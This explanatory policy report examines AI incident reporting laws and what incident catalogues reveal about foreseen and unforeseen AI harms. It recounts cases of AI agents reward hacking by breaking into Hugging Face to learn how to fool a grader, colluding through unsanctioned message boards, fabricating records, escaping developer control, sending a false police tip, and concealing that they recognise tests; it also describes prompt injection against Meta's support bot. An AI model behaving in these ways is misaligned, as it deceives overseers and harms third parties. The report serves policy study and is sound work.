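| California | 15 days or 24 hours | In force | No, according to state officials |
| New York | 72 hours | Begins in 2027 | Probably not, under the same definition |
| US federal guidance | "Immediately", according to the task force | Voluntary | It fits the definition of a control incident |

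California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. As far as anyone knows, the breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the remaining possible ground for reporting it is deception of the developer. The agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to use, and some fabricated records. The exemption for tests that bring out deception might not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But METR found that the agents were reasoning about how to fool an automated grader, not the people overseeing them. The state would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The officials' reading is therefore reasonable, and it means that California's law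 does not cover the best documented case of frontier models escaping their developer's control.

In Europe, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, violated no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the EU AI Act required a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

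Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which supports applying the exemption, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the exemption applied whenever a developer used an unreleased model, the Act would not cover some of the most capable systems when their developers know least about them.

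The AI Office has acted while lawyers still disagree. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

While the threshold is unclear, companies decide for themselves what to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal report about two other cases. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a message board. In the other, independent researchers say its agents tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, a public software registry, in May 2026. OpenAI says it could not confirm this. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the EU reporting duty narrowly. Fischer and Presta write that when one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal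 for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### Would the rules have caught the warnings?

One of OpenAI's warnings before the breach was the security alert of 27 June, which led staff to the agents' message board. Neither the EU nor California required a report, because nobody outside the company had been harmed. Under the federal definitions, which did not exist yet, the event would have been at least a near miss and probably a control incident.

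A duty to report it might still have achieved nothing, because people do not report warnings they do not recognise, and the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. The federal agencies therefore advise companies to agree in advance on indicators and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and to run drills. If OpenAI's list had included "agents are communicating through a channel we did not give them", the staff on call would have had less to judge for themselves.

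California's deadlines are also weak because they start only when the developer discovers the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline running from discovery would have allowed this delay of more than two months. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened it by a few days at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by weeks.

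### Why aviation collects near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. The near miss revealed the problem as clearly as a crash would have, and United warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way to warn those of other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

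The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response to this crash. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and look for hazards that need urgent attention. They may phone the person for details.
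3. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. It returns the part of the form with the person's name on it, which serves as proof of having reported.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter.

People have a good reason to use the system. If the FAA learns of a rule violation from another source, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

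NASA receives around 100,000 voluntary reports a year but warns that they cannot show how often anything happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report. That share also changes. When software began to alert supervisors to aircraft that strayed from their assigned altitude, pilots had more reason to protect themselves by reporting such errors, so reports could rise without more errors occurring. NASA also does not verify most accounts. The reports can show that a kind of failure exists and how it came about, and the number of reports is a minimum for how often it has happened.

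The same would be true of voluntary reports about AI, which would also be harder to keep confidential. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who wrote it because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But only a few companies run tens of thousands of agents at once, so a detailed report could easily identify the company even if it left out the name.

### The case for wider rules

GovAI argues that the public learned of the 2026 agent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and developers' own disclosures, although reporting laws already existed. It makes seven recommendations:

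1. **Include near misses in mandatory reporting.** OpenAI's June alert is the kind of event that this could cover.
2. **Cover training, testing and internal use.** Most of the serious agent cases happened during tests.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was voluntary, and its agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training.
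4. **Make it easier to trace agents to their developer.** Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the package service.
6. **Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours**, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.
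7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.** EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely.

Each recommendation matches a gap in a real case. None of them would help, though, if the developer never noticed the event.

Matias and Zhang go further, suggesting that laws define risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, and extend reporting along the whole supply chain. Laws that define a frontier model by the computing power or money used to train it can miss an agent built on a smaller model. They also miss much of what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the results. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer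 worm that adapts as it spreads. Their proposal would cover more of the danger, but it would also apply to a very large number of businesses with no safety staff.

### Objections and replies

Trivial reports could overwhelm regulators. OpenAI's agents exchanged so many messages before and during the breach that a badly written rule could count one event as thousands of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. Under such a system, a developer might have to report a breakout within days but could put blocked attempts in a quarterly summary. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favour combining mandatory and voluntary reports, with a separate channel for the public. The receiving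 agency would still need people to read the reports. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, identifies how to triage incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

Regulators could also start with security incidents, such as an agent gaining access to a computer system without permission. Such incidents are easier to recognise than "loss of control", and companies already have procedures for reporting cyberattacks. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not, and neither would the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted through a live State Department website when a practice version failed to load. A rule limited to security would be a reasonable first step, but it would miss agents that cause trouble through ordinary forms and messages.

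Reporting takes time away from dealing with the incident. From 2027, a developer might have to report one event separately in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and only the last two share a deadline. Latham & Watkins describe the EU's draft template for high-risk systems as extensive. Legislators can reduce this burden without raising the reporting threshold by accepting a short first report, as Article 73 does, or by letting one report satisfy several authorities, as California may do with a federal standard. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome.

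Written records create legal risk. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which Hoefer points out is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies might respond by writing vague reports or not investigating thoroughly. The European Commission says, according to act legal, that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop anyone from using the facts in it.

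Safe harbours are meant to solve this problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. The Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a policy would not bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors, so a company's lawyers might still advise caution.

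A safe harbour that is too generous could let a reckless company escape punishment by confessing promptly. Aviation's safe harbour limits this risk by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. Legislators could also protect only the report, so that victims could still sue over the conduct using other evidence. The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such liability is compatible with a safe harbour if the company pays for the damage but faces no extra penalty for reporting it.

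Finally, a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, so a government database of such reports would attract hackers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, though it may share the reports with other agencies and the federal government. This protects sensitive details, but another developer with the same weakness could wait months for the summary, which might not include enough detail to fix the problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, stresses getting information quickly to the people who can act on it. For an unpatched flaw in widely used software, that would mean telling the software's maintainers and other developers at once, and the public after a fix is available.

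## Which foreseen harms have not yet happened?

The public catalogues of AI incidents contain no mass-casualty biological attack that AI made possible, no AI-driven cyberattack that disabled critical infrastructure, and no AI system that people permanently lost control of. Many milder harms that experts expected are also nearly absent, but for some of them this is only weak evidence that they haven't happened.

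### How researchers listed the anticipated risks

The largest list of anticipated harms is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled from existing lists and described in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their April 2024 search for documents that classify AI risks returned 17,288 results. Machine-learning software ranked the results by likely relevance, and the team stopped after screening 7,945 because further screening seemed unlikely to find much more. They kept 43 documents. Experts later suggested others, and the version published in March 2026 draws on 74.

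Slattery and colleagues copied every risk in these documents, in the original words where possible, producing 1,725 entries. They then tried to sort the entries into an existing classification of language model risks, revising the categories until they worked. The resulting classification has 24 types of risk in seven groups. They could not place 219 entries, mostly because these were too vague or did not describe a risk.

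Many of the 1,725 entries describe the same dangers, because the source documents overlap. Unfair discrimination, for instance, appears in 63% of the documents. The typical document covers eight of the 24 types of risk, and none covers them all. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or how severe each risk is. The repository therefore shows which risks experts have paid attention to, and these may not be the most dangerous ones.

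### Which types are nearly empty

The AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes counts for 988 incidents that software has sorted into the same types. It gives figures only for the largest types and groups, so the small numbers in this table come from subtraction.

| Type of risk | Source documents that include it | Incidents, out of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 253 |
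| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 193 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 115 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | About 6 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | At most 8 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | About 4 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (six types) | 77% | At most 40 |

The second most commonly anticipated type, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, has about six incidents, partly because some of these harms appear not to have happened. A biological attack that killed thousands of people would be impossible to miss, so its absence from the catalogues is good evidence that there hasn't been one.

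For socioeconomic harm, a lack of recorded incidents is much weaker evidence that the harm hasn't happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found no more than three such incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025. But if AI gradually pushed down wages in an occupation, there would be no single event for newspapers to report. The count also depends on where people look. *Whose Risks Count?*, which merged three catalogues, found 65 cases of harm to the information ecosystem among just the 1,901 incidents it matched to company filings, compared with about four in the AIID's count.

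Weak regulation, competition between developers and a lack of transparency are among the 24 types, but they are conditions that make incidents more likely, not events. If a company rushed out a robotaxi to beat a rival and the car hit someone, the software would probably file the crash under lack of robustness, because it assigns only one type per incident. The "competitive dynamics" category would then stay empty even if competition had caused the crash.

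Only 3% of the source documents mention mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. Nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system can suffer, so an editor could not confirm such an incident even if many were taking place.

### What developers and researchers overlook

Model developers might anticipate different failures from people who write about risk. To find out, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). A model card is a page where a developer describes a model, ideally including its risks.

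Most developers had written nothing about risk. Only 64,116 cards had a section on it, and about 85% of these sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left in the template's placeholder text. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining 9,668 cards. Many developers had copied their text from other cards, and removing repeats left 2,863 different risks. They compared all the mentions, including repeats, with an earlier version of the MIT repository that had 967 risks, and with 869 incidents from the AIID.

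| Group of risks | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

In model cards, developers wrote mostly about biased or toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%), which together account for about half of the recorded incidents. They rarely considered what a dishonest person might do with a model that works well. One video model's card included the warning that it "outputs realistic faces", which is true but doesn't help anyone prevent a deepfake scam.

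Researchers gave more attention to malicious use, but still too little to match its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups give too little attention to fraud and manipulation. They do not criticise researchers for writing so much about socioeconomic harm, since slow harms seldom reach the news.

The comparison is weak evidence of neglect, because a list of risks need not have the same proportions as a list of incidents. Listing fraud once is enough to anticipate it, however often it later happens. Stronger evidence is that 63% of the documents behind the current repository do not include fraud. Malicious use has also grown as a share of incidents since Rao and colleagues collected their data, so model cards that ignore it are probably even less useful now.

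### How long predictions took to come true

Voice-cloning fraud came soon after researchers predicted it. In April 2017 a Canadian start-up, Lyrebird, published artificial speech that imitated well-known politicians. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that criminals could use such speech to impersonate people. Thirteen months later, a caller who sounded like a German chief executive persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI.

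Attackers took longer to profit from tricking AI systems into misusing their access. In September 2022 programmers showed that ordinary text could make an AI application ignore its developer's instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. At that time most such applications could do little except write. On 29 January 2026 Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", as *Whose Risks Count?* recounts. On 17 April hackers began taking over Instagram accounts by using simple text prompts to get Meta's support bot to link the accounts to new email addresses. They put some of the accounts up for sale.

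The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fulfilled two predictions. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI demonstrated it that December with a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In the 2026 breach, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a grader. The second prediction came in February 2025, when Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents might work together to get around safeguards. OpenAI's agents did roughly that on their message board.

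Multi-agent risks are one of the least anticipated types, included in only 7% of the documents in the MIT repository, yet they have caused a serious incident while much more widely feared risks have not. These cases are all predictions that came true, so they cannot be used to estimate how long other predictions will take. In the last two examples, the weakness was public for years but did serious damage only after companies gave AI systems enough access to cause it.

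### Mass-casualty biological misuse

To kill large numbers of people with a pathogen, an attacker would have to plan the attack, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce and spread enough of the pathogen, and act faster than the public health response. Failure at any stage could stop the attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax in 1993 failed.

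AI can already help with the planning. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult computer-based biology problems to 57 people without expertise in the field. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The comparison with experts may somewhat favor the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

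Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and here the evidence is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. Half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

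Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it.

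The trial leaves open whether AI made a difference. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

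The trial also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to acquire materials, and nobody tested production at scale or release. These steps would probably make an attack harder for a novice. But a malicious person with laboratory training would start from a much better position than the participants, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

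Developers assess their own newer models. Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Reaching a threshold means the developer thinks extra precautions are needed, not that anyone has carried out an attack.

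### A cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure

An attack on a power grid or water system would begin like most other hacks, with the attacker finding a way in, stealing credentials and moving between computers. The attacker would then usually have to reach the systems that control physical equipment, know how to cause a serious failure, and do enough damage that the operators could not quickly recover.

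AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, which would be the first part of an attack on essential services. The breach of Hugging Face used previously unknown software flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Agent Systems* page, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a company it had mistaken for a fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither attack involved industrial controls, and nobody has publicly documented an AI agent causing a prolonged failure of essential services.

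Human hackers have shown that the last steps are possible. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's office computers led the company to shut down a major US fuel pipeline for several days, so an attacker may not need to reach the industrial controls. An AI-driven attack would therefore require nothing new in principle. The danger is that AI could let less skilled people carry out such attacks, or let skilled ones attack many targets at once.

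The Ukrainian case is also evidence against the worst outcome, because staff restored power within hours by operating equipment by hand. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This helps only if operators install the fixes, which can be slow in a plant that has to keep running. In April 2026 Meta told investors that AI was speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities, and that companies might not be able to repair them as fast as they were found.

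At the end of 2022, only one of the companies studied in *Whose Risks Count?* warned investors about AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons, but 45% did by the third quarter of 2026. The increase is weak evidence that the danger itself has grown, because AI warnings in general surged after ChatGPT's release.

The lack of recorded attacks is less reassuring here than it is for biology. The public would notice a blackout but might never learn that the attackers had used AI, and a utility that stopped an attack early could keep quiet about it.

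### Lasting loss of control

People lost control of AI agents in 2026, but only temporarily. For the loss of control to last, an agent would have to pursue a goal against its developer's wishes, obtain the computing power or money it needed to keep running, and avoid or resist attempts to shut it down. Slattery and colleagues write that the most dangerous scenarios probably combine several abilities, such as deception, hacking and self-copying.

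Several of these abilities have appeared separately. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials and fabricated records, and an agent in AISI's test invented people to deceive a software maintainer. The University of Toronto's computer worm, which ran on local models, is the closest of these to a system that could survive without its developer, but people built it to spread.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some idea of how often agents misbehave inside AI companies. It grades the severity of 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three that OpenAI published, and two that companies shared anonymously. It leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so its cases are more informative about ordinary use than most laboratory demonstrations are. But it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not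 disclose.

There is no public case of an agent that supported itself for long outside its developer's control and then defeated a determined effort to remove it. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and companies can cut off stolen accounts once they notice them. The agents in the known incidents were also mostly trying to finish a test, which gave them little reason to go on afterwards.

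These are good reasons to think that lasting loss of control is harder than a break-in, but weaker reasons to think it cannot happen. Agents could hide more easily if models needed less hardware. An agent might also resist being switched off without wanting freedom, because it could not finish its task once it was off. The response to the Hugging Face breach also shows that a company cannot shut down agents it does not know have escaped.

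### Should documented harms come first?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take years to adopt a technology and adapt to it. If they are right, people will usually have time to notice problems as they emerge and respond to them. They are sceptical of numerical estimates for unprecedented catastrophes, and of policies based on those estimates. They prefer measures that make society resilient to many different problems, whether or not a particular prediction is correct.

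Narayanan and Kapoor still want better evidence about severe risks, and they want most protection against misuse to be outside the model, for example in the email systems that block phishing. They object to restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if one of those companies failed.

A practical argument for starting with documented harms is also that designers can test a safeguard against thousands of real scams, but can't check whether it would have stopped a catastrophe that never happened. Fraud and wrongful arrest have already hurt people. Yet documented harms get less attention in experts' lists. Only 37% of the documents in the MIT repository include fraud, while 60% include cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

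The case for preparing earlier rests on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report focuses on emerging risks, where this dilemma is sharpest. It describes the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for some other risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise describes the evidence on catastrophic risks as coming mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

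We can learn little about the likelihood of a rare event from a few years without one. If a certain kind of catastrophe had a 20% chance of happening each year, which would be alarmingly high, the chance of getting through four years without one would still be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT. Models have also changed so much in that time that the safety of the early ones is poor evidence about those released now.

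Sceptics can fairly reply that the same arithmetic does not show the risk is high. If an event that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but if the chance is 0.001%, the toll is ten. Nobody can determine from incident records which probability is closer to the truth, and a person could justify almost any policy by choosing a large enough disaster and guessing its probability.

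Researchers can narrow this disagreement without waiting for a disaster by running experiments on the separate steps. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI probably helped novices in the laboratory, but less than forecasters had expected, so both sides have reason to revise their views. Researchers could repeat the trial with newer models and with people who have some training. For cyberattacks, they could test whether AI agents can get from an office network to the controls of a simulated water plant.

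The two sides would still disagree about what to do while those results are uncertain. The most important question in that disagreement is whether people could recover from the first event. If a new kind of scam appears, banks can study the early cases and protect later customers, so waiting for evidence is a defensible policy, even though it doesn't help the first victims. If a released pathogen spread around the world, or people could not regain control of an AI system, the first case might do most of the damage. For harms of that kind, the absence of recorded incidents is a poor reason to delay designing safeguards, particularly when experiments have already shown some of the steps that would lead to them.

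## What can be inferred about failures nobody has foreseen?

Statistics can sometimes show how likely an unforeseen failure could still be, given the evidence, even though nobody can describe it. Engineers also have methods of looking for new failures before they happen. Both approaches rely on assumptions, several of which do not hold for AI systems.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot 10,000 times and finds no failures. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a sample can easily miss something rare. If each test has a probability p of failure, the probability of a clean record over n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so at 95% confidence:

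highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% after 10,000 tests without a failure. At ten million uses a day, that means up to 3,000 failures a day. The developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower that limit to one a day.

The limit is too low if the tests are not independent. Someone who writes 100 prompts and runs 100 slight variations of each may learn little more than they would from 100 tests, for which the limit is 3%. The limit is also too low if the grader misses failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles. A grader that checks only for abusive language will pass every polite answer that gives the wrong drug dose.

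### Types of incident with only one record

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a related problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good-Turing formula estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next incident is of a type not seen before:

missing mass ≈ number of types with exactly one record / total number of records

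Suppose one record is removed at random from a catalogue. Its type will be missing from the rest only if that record was the sole example. If 30 of 1,000 records are the only ones of their type, this happens 3% of the time, so about three of the next 100 incidents should be of a new type. Because of chance, the true figure could easily be 2% or 4%.

Good and George Toulmin later extended the method to estimate how many new types a catalogue would gain if it doubled in size. The estimate is the number of types seen once, minus those seen twice, plus those seen three times, and so on. If 30 types appear once, 12 twice, 6 three times and 3 four times, and the later terms roughly cancel out, the next 1,000 records would bring about 30 − 12 + 6 − 3 = 21 new types. Beyond a doubling, the estimate quickly becomes unstable.

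The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. Suppose editors sort the same 1,000 records in three ways:

| Basis for the types | Types with one record | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Broad group of harm | 0 | 0% |
| Kind of system and kind of harm | 30 | 3% |
| System, harm, setting and cause | 400 | 40% |

Whether the Hugging Face breach was a new type of incident depends on how narrowly the type is defined. It can be correctly described as "unauthorised access to a computer", which was nothing new, or as "agents in a test break into another company to find out how a grader works", which was a first. Safeguard designers can sensibly define types so that the same measure would stop most incidents of each type. Software that has to sort every incident into a fixed list of types can never identify a new one.

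The formula also treats incidents as draws from an unchanging pool, so no calculation on the records from before 2023 could have allowed for the surge in deepfakes after good image and video generators became widely available. Like capture-recapture, the method also cannot count types of incident that never reach the catalogue's sources.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A chatbot's answers vary at random, so a question that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to learn from tests where nothing went wrong. For each query, they measure the probability of a harmful answer, often by calculating it from the model's word probabilities. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

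In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries and wants to know about 100,000:

| The riskiest query in every | Probability of a harmful answer | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 10^−4 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 10^−3 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% | 10^−2.25 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% | 10^−1.69 |

Between the first two rows, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. In general, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

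log(1/n) = a × score + b

Here one query in n scores at least that high, and a and b come from the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line, because the tails of many distributions take this form.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

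In a second experiment, on ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give an assistant, and checked how each affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was five percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers in a quiz may not predict what it would do with real access.

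They also found that people could be very likely to get harmful information even when no single query reliably produced it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each query produces a harmful answer, the probability of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… For 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance, that probability is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas popular chatbots handle billions of queries. With only ten scores, luck can also affect the result. The method assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones, but attackers change their approach when one fails. A more fundamental limit is that researchers have to define a harmful behaviour before they can measure its probability, so they can use the method to predict that a familiar kind of failure will occur after release, but not to discover an unfamiliar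 kind.

### When one event outweighs all the others

Suppose that most incidents cost $10,000, but one in 10,000 costs $1 billion. The true average is then about $110,000. A catalogue of 1,000 incidents has about a 90% chance of containing no billion-dollar incident, in which case its average would be $10,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure. If it contained one, its average would be about nine times too high.

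Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. A common model is the power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss the model covers. The smaller α is, the larger the share of total losses that comes from extreme events. When α is 1 or less, the model has no finite average, and the average on record tends to keep rising as more events are recorded. The largest loss among n events grows roughly as n^(1/α).

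In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found an α of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each breach. At that value, ten times as many breaches would make the worst one about 27 times as large.

Losses from AI may follow a similar pattern, but there is too little evidence to tell. Severity ratings in the catalogues are rough, and α depends on the few largest events. An estimate of 1.0 based on the ten largest has a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to tell whether a stable average exists. Real losses also have a maximum, which the formula doesn't include. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million after a faulty update reactivated old code. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, so it was close to the maximum, which Srivastava and Sah put at about $500 million. The maximum can be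 much higher when other people bear the damage.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results can support inferences about a model only if it behaves in tests as it does in use. Models increasingly recognise tests, and some then act differently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. A year later, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. That figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

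A model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). A drop in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

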